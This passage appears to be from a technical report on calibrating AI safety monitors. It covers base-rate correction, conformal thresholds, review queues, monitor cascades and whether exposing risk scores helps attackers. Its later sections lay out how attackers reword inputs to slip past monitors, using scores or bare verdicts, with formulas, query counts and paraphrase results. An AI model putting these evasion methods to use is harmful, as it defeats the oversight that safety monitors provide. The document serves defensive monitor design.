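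Hu also compared asking a model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10 with reading the probability of its answer. For all six models, the rating was better calibrated, but the probability was better at ranking errors. An operator with access to both should generally choose the probability and rescale it, because rescaling can fix poor calibration but not a poor ranking.

The same trade-off appears among specialised monitors. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of a text and tests which label, "safe" or "unsafe", makes the hidden words easier to predict. Its average ECE on seven datasets was 8.75 per cent, against 13.84 per cent for the largest Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.941 against 0.927. Llama Guard 3 came close to LLaDA-Guard on calibration, at 9.51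 per cent, but ranked cases less well, at 0.873. LLaDA-Guard's ECE ranged from 1.9 to 16.0 per cent across the datasets, a wider gap than the one between its average and Qwen3Guard's.

Lek and colleagues also measured the *overconfident error rate*, the share of all cases that a monitor gets wrong with over 90 per cent confidence. If the operator sends only uncertain cases for review, these are the mistakes a reviewer is least likely to see. Qwen3Guard had a much higher rate than LLaDA-Guard. ECE can miss this kind of failure. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same ECE, 12.7 and 12.6 per cent, but Llama Guard 4's log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, was more than three times as high.

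Some monitors barely produce graded scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares two monitors that check the answers of models handling both text and images. ResponseGuard computes a probability in a single pass. Its ECE was 4.3 per cent, and rescaling with a single temperature reduced it to 1.5 per cent. GuardReasoner-VL generates about 238 tokens of reasoning before giving a verdict. The two were about equally good at classifying responses, with F1 scores of 77.3 and 76.6 respectively, but 99.8 per cent of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were zero or one. When Na limited false positives to 1 per cent, GuardReasoner-VL kept only about a tenth of its recall.

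This probably happens because the written reasoning reaches a conclusion before the monitor gives its verdict, which leaves little doubt in the final probability. But Na tested only one reasoning monitor, and the two monitors differ in their base models and training, so the result doesn't show that reasoning always ruins a score. An operator who published such a monitor's score would give readers almost no information beyond the verdict.

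Running a monitor several times and averaging the results can create a finer scale. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness, averaging three runs increased the number of different scores from 33 to 105. Recall rose from 28.5 to 73.2 per cent at a false positive rate of about 0.5 per cent. GuardReasoner-VL would probably gain less, because regenerating its reasoning changed only 2.5 per cent of its verdicts on text.

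### Correcting for the base rate

About half of the items in Hu's benchmark are harmful, far more than in most products, so scores calibrated on it need the odds adjustment from the previous section. Suppose a monitor calibrated on data that is half unsafe gives a request a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a product where 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe, the odds become 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9 per cent.

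| Score calibrated on half-unsafe data | Probability of being unsafe where the base rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

A developer who wants to block at a 10 per cent chance of harm would need a threshold of about 0.991 on the old scale. An ECE calculated with ten equal bins gives little information about scores in this region, because 0.91 and 0.999 fall in the same bin even though their corrected probabilities are about 1 per cent and 50 per cent.

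Small errors near the top of the scale also become important. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that when the base rate changes, an error stays the same size in log-odds but can grow or shrink in probability. If a monitor gives 0.99 where 0.98 would be right, the error is only one percentage point on the benchmark. In the product, the corrected probability is 9.0 per cent when it should be 4.7 per cent.

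The correction works only for what *Shift Happens* (2021) calls *prior probability shift*, where the proportions change but each kind of input looks the same as before. Moving from a safety benchmark to a product often changes more than the proportions. XSTest, for example, includes harmless prompts written to look dangerous, which customers of an online shop would seldom send. Fewer of the shop's harmless messages would score 0.9, so the true probability that a message with that score is harmful could be well above 0.9 per cent.

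The corrected figure is therefore only a first estimate, and the operator should check it against labels from its own traffic. At this base rate, a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain only about ten unsafe ones, so it is better to sample heavily from requests with high scores.

### Inputs chosen for their low scores

Even a perfectly calibrated score describes a group of inputs, and an attacker doesn't choose from that group at random. In the shop example, 9,600 messages scored 0.002 and 20 of them were unsafe. Suppose 100 attackers each reword a harmful request until it also scores 0.002. The group now has 9,700 messages, of which 120, or about 1.2 per cent, are unsafe. The shop's overall ECE is still about 1 per cent, so a routine calibration check would raise little concern, even though all 100 harmful requests passed the monitor.

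The base-rate correction can't fix this, because the attackers have changed what unsafe messages look like as well as how many there are. Recalibrating on known attacks helps with similar attacks, but attackers can then search for messages that get a low score under the new calibration. The 0.002 is still a reasonable estimate of the risk for an ordinary customer's message, but it doesn't estimate the risk for a message whose sender may have searched for a low score.

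Scores vary enough with wording that an attacker could search for a phrasing the monitor scores as safe. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how six open monitors responded to paraphrases of the same answer. In one example, a monitor gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Depending on the monitor, 36 to 75 per cent of the answers classified as unsafe with high confidence had at least one paraphrase classified as safe.

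Those percentages may overstate the problem. Several are round numbers, which suggests small groups. One small language model also both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept their meaning, so some may have lost the harmful content. But the paraphrases were not designed to fool the monitors, and a deliberate search could find more effective ones. Pinneri and Louizos trained the monitors to score paraphrases consistently, which reduced ECE by up to 40 per cent. It also cut the average rate at which paraphrases changed the verdict, from 44.5 to 24.7 per cent for the larger Llama Guard, which still leaves an attacker many chances.

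Calibration can fail under attack even when the verdicts stay accurate. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 per cent on jailbreak prompts but an ECE of 34.9 per cent. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports attacks that made confidence scores much less reliable without changing accuracy, even for classifiers trained to resist attacks on their accuracy. It proposes a mathematical upper limit on calibration error under attack, but the limit applies only to the input changes covered by the proof, and it would be hard to cover every way of rewording a request.

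### Claims that survive an attack

An operator can still make a reliable claim about harmless inputs, because attackers who disguise unsafe requests don't change how harmless ones score. Bista and colleagues use *conformal prediction*, a method that compares each new score with those of n inputs known to be harmless:

p-value = (1 + number of harmless inputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

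The p-value measures how unusual such a high score would be for a harmless input, not the probability that the input is unsafe. If 19 of 2,000 harmless examples score at least as high as a message, its p-value is (19 + 1)/(2,000 + 1), just under 1 per cent. An operator who flags every message with a p-value of 1 per cent or less will flag at most 1 per cent of harmless messages on average. This holds however poorly calibrated the original score is, provided the examples and future harmless messages come from the same population and the operator finalised the monitor before collecting the scores.

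The method lowered Claude's false positive rate from 4.0 to 0.8 per cent, but it also lowered recall from 93.8 to 87.5 per cent. With GPT-4o's ten-value scale, recall fell from 88.7 to 56.4 per cent, which Bista and colleagues considered too low to use. The guarantee covers only false positives, so an operator has to measure recall separately, and attackers can still reduce recall.

The guarantee also weakens when harmless traffic changes. A monitor based on the language model BERT, with a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, flagged 2.1 per cent of legitimate emails when the harmless examples used to set its threshold came from one email collection and the test emails from another. With only 100 examples, the average rate was below the target but the rate for an individual sample could exceed it, and Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000. The operator must also protect the examples,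 because attackers who can add many harmless but suspicious-looking messages to them can raise the score needed for a flag.

A high score is easier to interpret than a low one, because someone trying to get an unsafe request past the monitor has no reason to raise its score. An operator could therefore publish a statement like "at most 1 per cent of harmless messages from customers like those we sampled in October score this high". The operator could also publish the share of low-scoring messages in the same sample that were unsafe, along with the base rate and the monitor's version. It should say that this share describes only the sample, because a message that someone has reworded to score low could still be unsafe, however small the share is.

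## Sending uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model

Instead of blocking or passing every case immediately, an operator can send some to a human reviewer or a slower, more capable model. A score helps it choose which cases are worth the expense. The theory behind this choice is *selective prediction*, in which a classifier decides only the cases where its confidence is high enough and abstains on the rest. *Deferral* means handing those remaining cases to a person or another model.

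### When a review is worth its cost

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for abstaining. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states the rule for two labels, which is to abstain whenever the probability of the more likely label is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad a mistake is compared with an abstention. If a mistake is five times as bad, the threshold is 0.8, because below that point the chance of a mistake is more than one in five, and abstaining is better on average.

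A monitor's two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. The more general rule, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, set out, is to abstain when even the cheapest decision has a higher expected cost than abstaining. Let C_R be the cost of reviewing one case, and assume the reviewer is always right. With C_FN and C_FP again standing for the costs of a wrong pass and a wrong block, a review is cheaper than either decision when:

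C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

The crime fiction site assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong block and 9 to a wrong pass. If it assigns a loss of 0.2 to a review, it should review messages with a probability between about 0.02 and 0.8. The table applies this to the 10,000 messages from the shop example.

| Score | Messages | Cost of passing all | Cost of blocking all | Cost of reviewing all | Cheapest action |
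|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 810 | 10 | 20 | Block |
| 0.3 | 300 | 810 | 210 | 60 | Review |
| 0.002 | 9,600 | 180 | 9,580 | 1,920 | Pass |

With the cheapest actions, the total cost is 250, compared with 400 if the site blocks everything above its threshold of 0.1 and reviews nothing. Most of that saving comes from having reviewers, since a site that received only verdicts could review all 400 flagged messages for a total cost of 260. The score saves only 10 more because reviews in this example are cheap and unlimited.

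Like the cost formula, this rule depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked better than Chow's rule on remote-sensing images. An operator that doubts its monitor's calibration can similarly tune the lower and upper ends of the review range separately on labeled cases.

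Some systems use a simpler rule and escalate any score within a fixed margin of the threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) warns that the margin must suit the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 escalates scores from 0.10 to 0.20. A margin of 0.15 escalates everything from 0 to 0.30, and the second check then takes most of the processing time. Using the same margin on both sides also works poorly when one type of error is worse than the other. The fiction site's review range, for example, extends 0.08 below its threshold and 0.7 above it.

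### Coverage and the mistakes that remain

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses two numbers to describe a classifier that can abstain. *Coverage* is the share of cases it decides. *Selective risk* is the average penalty for mistakes across all the cases it decides, which is the error rate if every mistake counts as 1.

At a threshold of 0.2, the shop's monitor makes 240 mistakes on 10,000 messages, an error rate of 2.4 per cent. If it abstains on the 300 messages scored 0.3, coverage falls to 97 per cent and 30 mistakes remain among 9,700 decisions, an error rate of 0.3 per cent. However, 20 of those 30 are unsafe messages that scored 0.002, so no reviewer would see them.

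A *risk-coverage curve* plots a classifier's error rate on the cases it decides against its coverage, the share of cases it decides. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, describe an image classifier that gets about 29 per cent of images wrong when it decides all of them, but only about 6 per cent wrong on the half where it is most confident. If it were always less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, it could decide about 71 per cent of the images without an error.

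The *area under the risk-coverage curve*, or AURC, is the average error rate across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It falls if the classifier makes fewer mistakes or if its confidence scores do better at ranking mistakes below correct answers. To isolate the ranking, Geifman and colleagues subtract the lowest area possible for a classifier with the same number of mistakes. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) points out that the result still depends on the classifier's overall accuracy.

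AURC is a poor guide for choosing a monitor when the review team is small. As Franc and colleagues explain, it equals the error rate an operator should expect if it picks its coverage at random. An operator with enough staff to review 1 per cent of its traffic needs to know the error rate at 99 per cent coverage, which the average can hide. Counting all mistakes equally is also misleading when unsafe cases are rare. If 100 requests in a million are unsafe, a monitor that passes everything has an error rate of only 0.01 per cent but misses every unsafe request. An operator should therefore plot the share of unsafe cases missed as a separate curve.

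Some operators would rather set a maximum error rate than put a cost on each review. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) developed a way to do this by testing confidence thresholds on a labeled sample. For each threshold, their method counts the mistakes among the cases above it and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It then looks for the threshold that keeps the most cases while holding this upper limit below the target. On a set of images in ten categories, they set a target of 1 per cent, with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing to meet it. The classifier decided 79 per cent of the test images and got 0.9 per cent of those wrong, compared with about 6.5 per cent when it decided every image.

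The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same population as the sample, so it doesn't cover requests that attackers have reworded to score low. But it doesn't require calibrated scores. Franc and colleagues proved that an operator should use the same kind of rule whether it sets a penalty for abstaining, a maximum error rate or a minimum share of cases to decide. It should rank cases by the expected loss from deciding them, abstain above some cutoff, and choose at random among cases tied at the cutoff if it can't defer them all. Setting a penalty requires calibrated probabilities. With an error limit or a fixed number of reviews, the score only has to put the cases in the right order, even if it is as poorly calibrated as Gemma's in Hu's tests.

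### A queue with 500 places

Ranking becomes much more valuable when reviews are scarce. A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are unsafe, and has enough staff to review 500 of them. Its monitor has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, so it flags 90 unsafe requests and 9,999 harmless ones, 10,089 in all.

If the reviewers receive only verdicts, they have no reason to choose one flagged request over another. A random 500 would contain, on average, between four and five unsafe requests. If they also receive scores, and the 490 highest-scoring requests include 40 unsafe ones, reviewing those 490 would find about nine times as many unsafe requests.

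| | Verdicts, 500 random reviews | Scores, top 490 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests found | about 4.5 | 40 |
| Harmless requests reviewed | about 495.5 | 450 |
| Unsafe requests flagged but not reviewed | about 85.5 | 50 |
| Harmless requests flagged but not reviewed | about 9,503.5 | 9,549 |

To find 40 unsafe requests from verdicts alone, the service would need almost 4,500 reviews a day.

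Selective prediction sends uncertain cases to review, and here those are the requests with the highest scores, because so few requests are unsafe. Even among the top 490, only about 8 per cent are unsafe, but these are still the requests where passing is most likely to be a mistake. If some requests were almost certainly unsafe, the service could block them automatically and use its reviews for those with the next-highest scores.

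The service must still block or pass more than 9,500 flagged requests that nobody reviews. Blocking them would turn away thousands of harmless customers every day, while passing them would let 50 unsafe requests through, even when scores determine which requests get reviewed. A better ranking helps reviewers catch more unsafe requests, but the service still needs the cost formula to decide what to do with the rest.

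A binary verdict with a stricter threshold could work as well on an ordinary day. If the provider raised the threshold until the monitor flagged only 490 requests, the reviewers could read them all and find the same 40 unsafe ones. Scores are more useful when traffic changes. If traffic doubled and its mix stayed the same, the stricter threshold would flag 980 requests, 80 of them unsafe, and reviewers who read 500 at random would find about 41. With scores, they could read the highest-scoring requests first and find more, without waiting for the provider to adjust the threshold.

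The advantage disappears if the scores are too coarse. A monitor might give thousands of requests the same top score if it were like those that gave almost 40,000 emails only 10 or 11 different scores. Reviewers would then have to choose at random again. Reviewing the highest scores first also misses attackers who have lowered their scores. The ten spare reviews would probably not catch them, since only 10 of the 989,911 unflagged requests are unsafe.

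### Cheap monitors that call expensive ones

A larger model can take the reviewer's place. In a *cascade*, a small monitor screens all traffic and the larger model checks only the cases that look suspicious. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small monitor because each one leads to another check instead of a refusal. Research on overseeing AI agents that may be untrustworthy similarly uses suspicion scores to choose which actions a trusted model or a person should check.

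Cunningham and colleagues tested a cascade at Anthropic in which a cheap monitor checked all traffic and passed about 10 per cent of it to an expensive one. The cheap monitor cost about a third as much to run on the same traffic, but it accounted for about 77 per cent of the total cost because it checked everything. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than their earlier single monitor, but a newer expensive model would have given a threefold saving by itself, so the rest of the redesign contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

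Using a probe as the low-compute monitor cut the system's computation by another factor of 8, because a probe reuses calculations the main model has already done. In a trial on production traffic, the final version flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges. Paid testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it and found no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

It is less clear that adding a low-compute first check leaves the defense as strong. Testers found serious vulnerabilities in the cascade without probes at almost the same rate as in the single monitor, about 0.009 per thousand queries. But those rates come from only five discoveries in one system and two in the other, and the cascade used newer models. Experts outside the paid program also found methods that worked across all the questions against the cascade without probes, though they needed substantial effort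 and automated tools.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind cascade that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade treats a request as safe if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if it is above an upper one. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides the cases in between. When the probe passed about 8 per cent of cases to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. A cascade can outperform the language model alone if the probe is right about some easy cases that the language model gets wrong.

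Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The cascade probably deferred fewer or shorter requests in that setting, since running Flash on 8 per cent of average-length requests would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them. Their results informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but they found their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

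OpenAI also uses a two-step check, described in *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that surveys how AI companies screen traffic. A fast classifier looks for biology-related content in traffic to GPT-5's thinking models, and a reasoning model then determines whether the user can see the response.

A cascade with a single escalation threshold needs only a verdict, "escalate" or "don't escalate". Google's design needs three possible results, and Anthropic's needs the score itself, because the final decision combines the probe's score with the classifier's. The operator also needs scores during testing, to choose how much traffic to escalate.

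A weak first check limits the whole cascade, because the stronger monitor never sees the cases that the first one passes. If the first monitor sends on 60 per cent of unsafe cases, overall recall can't exceed 60 per cent. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this effect on attacks against websites. Its main screening model, Jev, escalated 99 per cent of "traversal" attacks, a type missing from its training data, and about 5 per cent of harmless requests. The paper then tested cheaper filters in front of Jev to save money, each forwarding the 20 per cent of traffic it ranked as most suspicious. The cascade escalated only 19 per cent of the traversal attacks with a simple filter that looks at short sequences of text, and 79 per cent with the small language model ModernBERT.

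A rule-based filter, not trained on attacks, did much better on traversal, at 97 per cent. But the cascade escalated 73 per cent of recent real-world attacks, against 98 per cent for Jev alone, and only 29 per cent of attempts to bypass a login. The rules gave most of those attempts a score of zero, the same as most harmless traffic, so changing the threshold would not have helped. An operator should test the first monitor on kinds of attack it was not built for, and measure the share it forwards as well as the whole system's accuracy.

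*Escalate or Close* also gives a simple way to tell which stage of a cascade costs more. If the second check examines 5 per cent of traffic, it costs more overall than the first once one examination costs more than 20 screenings, or $0.0005 at Jev's prices. The invented service reviews 500 requests in a million, or 0.05 per cent, so its break-even point is 2,000 screenings, or about 5 cents. Almost any human review costs more than that, so paying for a better first monitor may be cheaper than hiring more reviewers.

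### How poor calibration fills the queue

A fixed confidence threshold may defer far more cases than planned when the input changes. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a monitor that has to judge formats missing from its training data, such as new kinds of agent log and customer-written rules.

They presented each of 1,000 safety cases in several forms, including a single prompt, a conversation and a record of an AI agent's actions. They then fine-tuned a small version of Qwen3Guard to give consistent answers across the forms. Part of the training penalized the monitor for being more confident about one form of a case than its average performance on the other forms justified. The penalty for too little confidence had half the weight, because unnecessary deferrals do less harm than confident mistakes.

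To test deferral, Pham and colleagues chose a confidence threshold at which the monitor decided at least 80 per cent of cases in familiar formats. They then applied the same threshold to three benchmarks with new formats and compared the monitor with a version trained without the confidence penalties.

| Benchmark | Deferred without confidence training | Deferred with confidence training | F1 on decided cases, without | F1 on decided cases, with |
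|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent logs) | 66% | 27% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench (agents under written policies) | 58% | 22% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench (rules that change from case to case) | 59% | 24% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

An operator that planned to send reviewers at most 20 per cent of cases would have had to send them about 60 per cent. An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted the problem, because the two versions were almost equally accurate when they decided every case. But their ECE was 25 to 38 per cent without the confidence training and 6 to 10 per cent with it.

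The version without confidence training did better on the cases it decided, but it decided only the easiest ones. Because the two versions decided different sets of cases, their F1 scores can't show which one ranks its mistakes better. That would require comparing their error rates at the same coverage.

An operator can also control the size of its queue without labels or better calibration, by measuring confidence on a day's traffic and setting the threshold so that 20 per cent of cases fall below it. This keeps the workload steady but doesn't ensure that the remaining 80 per cent are safe to decide automatically. If the new format is harder for the monitor, the error rate on those cases will rise, and the operator will need labeled examples to measure the increase.

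### Rebuilding confidence from verdicts

A company that buys a monitor may receive verdicts without scores, and privacy rules may stop its staff from reading customers' messages to check the verdicts. *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft study (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), tested whether such a company could estimate which verdicts to trust.

Faulkner and colleagues train a separate "correctness model" on public safety datasets. It receives a text and the monitor's verdict, and predicts whether the verdict is right. A 70 per cent chance that a "safe" verdict is right implies a 30 per cent chance that the text is unsafe, so the model in effect turns the verdict back into a score. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, they tested on each of 13 datasets after training on the other 12. They used three open monitors, Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, in place of commercial ones.

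The most accurate approach was to show GPT-5.4 ten labeled examples and ask whether each new verdict was correct. For Granite Guardian's verdicts, GPT-5.4's judgments were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for trusting every verdict. GPT-5.4's best gains were smaller for the two stronger monitors, at 11 points for Qwen3Guard and 14 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Fine-tuned smaller models gained up to about 15 points, but one of them did worse than trusting every verdict from either of the stronger monitors.

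Part of this gain may come from using a more capable model, because detecting that a "safe" verdict is wrong requires detecting that the text is unsafe. The experiments don't test how well GPT-5.4 classifies the text without seeing the monitor's verdict, so it is unclear how much the verdict contributes.

Faulkner and colleagues also couldn't use GPT-5.4, their best correctness model, to rank cases, because the service they used returned only the model's answer and not its probability. This was the same limitation they were trying to overcome in the monitors. The ranking results therefore come from the fine-tuned models and from small networks that take a numerical summary of the text as input.

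The best of these reduced AURC from 0.33–0.44, depending on the monitor, to 0.17–0.22. If the company accepted a 15 per cent error rate, it could keep 37.5 to 52 per cent of the monitor's decisions and would have to send the rest elsewhere. At 10 per cent, it could keep 24 to 36 per cent. These error rates don't predict those of an ordinary product, because the datasets contain many attacks and the monitors missed about half of the unsafe inputs. But the results suggest that a company relying on rebuilt confidence would need a second check able to handle much of its traffic.

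The estimated probabilities were also unreliable, with an expected calibration error of at least 20.6 per cent for every combination of monitor and correctness model. A company that can't label its own traffic therefore can't reliably find the threshold that gives a 15 per cent error rate. It can still send its least trusted verdicts for review, up to a fixed limit, because that requires only a ranking.

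Performance varied widely across the 13 datasets. For Qwen3Guard, GPT-5.4 improved on the verdicts in only six to eight of them, depending on how the researchers chose its instructions and examples. Results were much worse under the strictest privacy rules, when even software can't read the text and the correctness model receives only a scrambled fingerprint of it. At a 10 per cent error rate, this version kept 14.4 per cent of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions and less than 2 per cent of the other two monitors'. A provider that already has a useful score can spare its customers this work by sharing the score.

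### Where the score has to go

For reviews and cascades, the score has to reach the software that decides where each case goes next. In Anthropic's and Google's cascades, that software belongs to the company that runs the monitor, so the company can rank and defer cases without releasing a score. For a developer with its own review team, it may be enough for the provider to add a third result, "review", between "pass" and "block", if the team can read every case it receives. A team with too many cases to read also needs a score or a priority level to sort them. The user who sent the request doesn't need to see the score, although a longer wait may reveal that the request is getting a second check.

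## Comparing an attacker's search with and without scores

A user who sees the monitor's scores can use them to search for wording that passes. If a request scores 0.97 and a reworded version scores 0.85, the user learns that the rewording helped, even though the monitor flagged both. A user who sees only the two identical verdicts learns almost nothing about whether it helped.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls a search that uses returned scores a *score-based attack* and one that uses only the final label a *decision-based attack*. Hiding the score prevents only score-based attacks, so its value to an operator depends on how much harder a decision-based attack is. Most measurements of that difference come from image classifiers, which attackers fool by adding a faint pattern to a picture.

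### How a score guides the search

The simplest way for an attacker to use a score is to make a random change and keep it only if the score falls. The Square Attack, one of 20 attacks surveyed in *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), does this by adding coloured squares to an image and keeping those that push the classifier towards a mistake. An attacker using this rule only needs to know which of two scores is lower, so a score that only ranks cases is as useful to them as a calibrated probability.

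A second approach estimates how steeply the score changes. Let s(x) be the score when one feature of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, has the value x. The attacker raises the feature by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two scores:

slope ≈ (s(x + h) − s(x − h)) / 2h

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 gives a score of 0.902 and darkening it by 0.01 gives 0.898, the slope is 0.004/0.02, or 0.2, so darkening the pixel lowers the score. The slopes for all the features together make up the *gradient*, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The attacker moves the input in the opposite direction to lower the score.

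This *finite-difference* method needs two queries per feature, and an image can have hundreds of thousands of features. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost by changing every pixel at once in random directions. For a monitor's score, their estimate is:

gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [s(x + σu_i) − s(x − σu_i)] × u_i

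Here x is the whole input, u_i is a random direction, n is the number of directions, and σ is the step size. Directions that change the score more get more weight in the sum. The method needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier attacks that estimated the gradient pixel by pixel.

Neither approach works directly with verdicts. Far from the threshold, the monitor flags the input both before and after a small change, so the difference between the two verdicts is zero whichever small change the attacker tries.

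### Ten possible edits

Suppose an attacker has ten possible edits to a flagged input. The edits lower the monitor's log-odds by 0.2, 0.4, and so on up to 2.0, and their effects add up. The monitor flags any input with a probability above 0.5, which is a log-odds of 0, and this input starts at a log-odds of 3.5. The attacker doesn't know which edits are strongest and can use only two, because each one removes some of the content that made the request useful.

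| Input sent | Log-odds relative to threshold | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +3.5 | 0.971 | Flagged |
| With the 0.2 edit | +3.3 | 0.964 | Flagged |
| With the 1.0 edit | +2.5 | 0.924 | Flagged |
| With the 1.8 edit | +1.7 | 0.846 | Flagged |
| With the 2.0 edit | +1.5 | 0.818 | Flagged |
| With the 1.8 and 2.0 edits | −0.3 | 0.426 | Passed |

An attacker who already knows the original's score can test each of the ten edits once and learn how much it changes the score. The attacker then combines the two strongest edits in an eleventh query, which passes.

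Without scores, the same ten tests all return "flagged". The attacker then has to try pairs, and only 2 of the 45 succeed. Both combine the 2.0 edit with another edit, either the 1.8 or the 1.6. The next-best pairs lower the log-odds by 3.4, just short of the threshold. Trying pairs in random order takes about 15 queries on average and 44 at worst.

An attacker who skips single edits and tries only pairs therefore needs about 15 queries instead of 11, so hiding the score achieves little in this case. Hiding it slows the attacker more when there are more edits to choose from. If there are 100 edits and the only pair that works is the two strongest, the scored search takes 101 queries, while guessing pairs takes almost 2,500 on average.

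The example also depends on the limit of two edits. Making all ten edits would lower the log-odds by 11, so the input would pass on the first attempt without a score to guide the attacker. A score helps an attacker find a version that passes and still keeps the content, which is harder than finding one that only passes.

### How much the attacker learns from one answer

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A verdict therefore gives at most one bit, and less if the attacker expects one verdict more than the other. When an attacker tries a random pair of edits with a 2 in 45 chance of passing, the verdict gives about 0.26 bits on average. An attacker who already knows that no single edit is enough learns nothing from testing one.

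A score with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits, compared with at most one bit for a binary verdict. It usually carries less than 6.7 bits because some values are much more likely than others. Ten edits can be ranked from strongest to weakest in 3,628,800 ways, so identifying the correct ranking takes about 21.8 bits. An attacker would need at least 22 verdicts to do this, but only ten sufficiently precise scores.

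Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a formula for the number of queries an attack needs:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

Here ε is the chance of failure the attacker will accept, and I is the number of useful bits in each answer. If the attacker accepts a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives 67 queries at 0.1 bits per answer and 665 at 0.01 bits. The formula is more reliable as a guide to how the number of queries grows than as a strict minimum. For example, if a single one-bit verdict settled the attacker's question, one query would be enough, but the formula would give seven.

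Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relationship on seven language models, using attacks that extracted hidden instructions, obtained harmful answers or recovered information the models had been trained to forget. Attackers needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the model's answers, and about 100 when they also saw its *logits*, the numbers it uses to choose each word. Attacks that didn't adapt to the answers gained nothing from the logits.

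That tenfold difference is some of the most relevant evidence for text, but the logits came from the model under attack, not from a separate monitor. Logits cover every word the model might write next, so they can contain much more information than one risk score.

### Finding a direction from verdicts

Verdicts are most informative near the threshold, where a small change to the input can alter them. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that decision-based attacks, which use only verdicts, are harder to design because they have to search this narrow region.

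The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, was the first effective decision-based attack on large image classifiers. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, which can be random noise. It then moves towards the original picture in small steps and keeps only the steps that leave the classifier wrong. It also adjusts the size of its sideways steps so that about half of them succeed, because each verdict then gives close to one bit of information.

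An attacker who sees only binary verdicts can infer the boundary's orientation from which changes pass. Suppose the attacker tries 200 small random changes to an input at the threshold. Of the 100 changes that include a certain feature, 65 pass, compared with 35 of the other 100. The feature evidently moves the input towards acceptance, though a single verdict could not have shown this. Repeating the comparison for other features gives an estimate of the gradient's direction.

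Suppose the attacker in the ten-edit example has another version of the input that starts only 1.1 above the threshold, and the edits have the same effects on it. When the attacker tests each edit on this version, only the five strongest pass. The attacker then tests those five on a version that starts 1.7 above the threshold, and only the 1.8 and 2.0 edits pass. The attacker has now found the best pair in 15 queries and can apply both edits to the original in the sixteenth.

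With ten edits, halving the candidates each time is no faster than guessing pairs. With 100, it takes about 200 queries, compared with 101 for the scored search and almost 2,500 for guessing. The attacker also needs some queries to find versions at suitable distances from the threshold. Even so, hiding the score multiplies the number of queries by a little more than two if the attacker uses halving, compared with about 25 for guessing.

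Attackers can also build a substitute for the missing score. Ilyas and colleagues add random noise to many copies of an image and count how many receive the label they want. The count is higher when the image is further inside the region with that label, so it rises and falls much as a score would. This method needs many verdicts. When about half the copies receive the label, 100 verdicts estimate that share with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and reducing the error to 1 point takes 2,500 verdicts.

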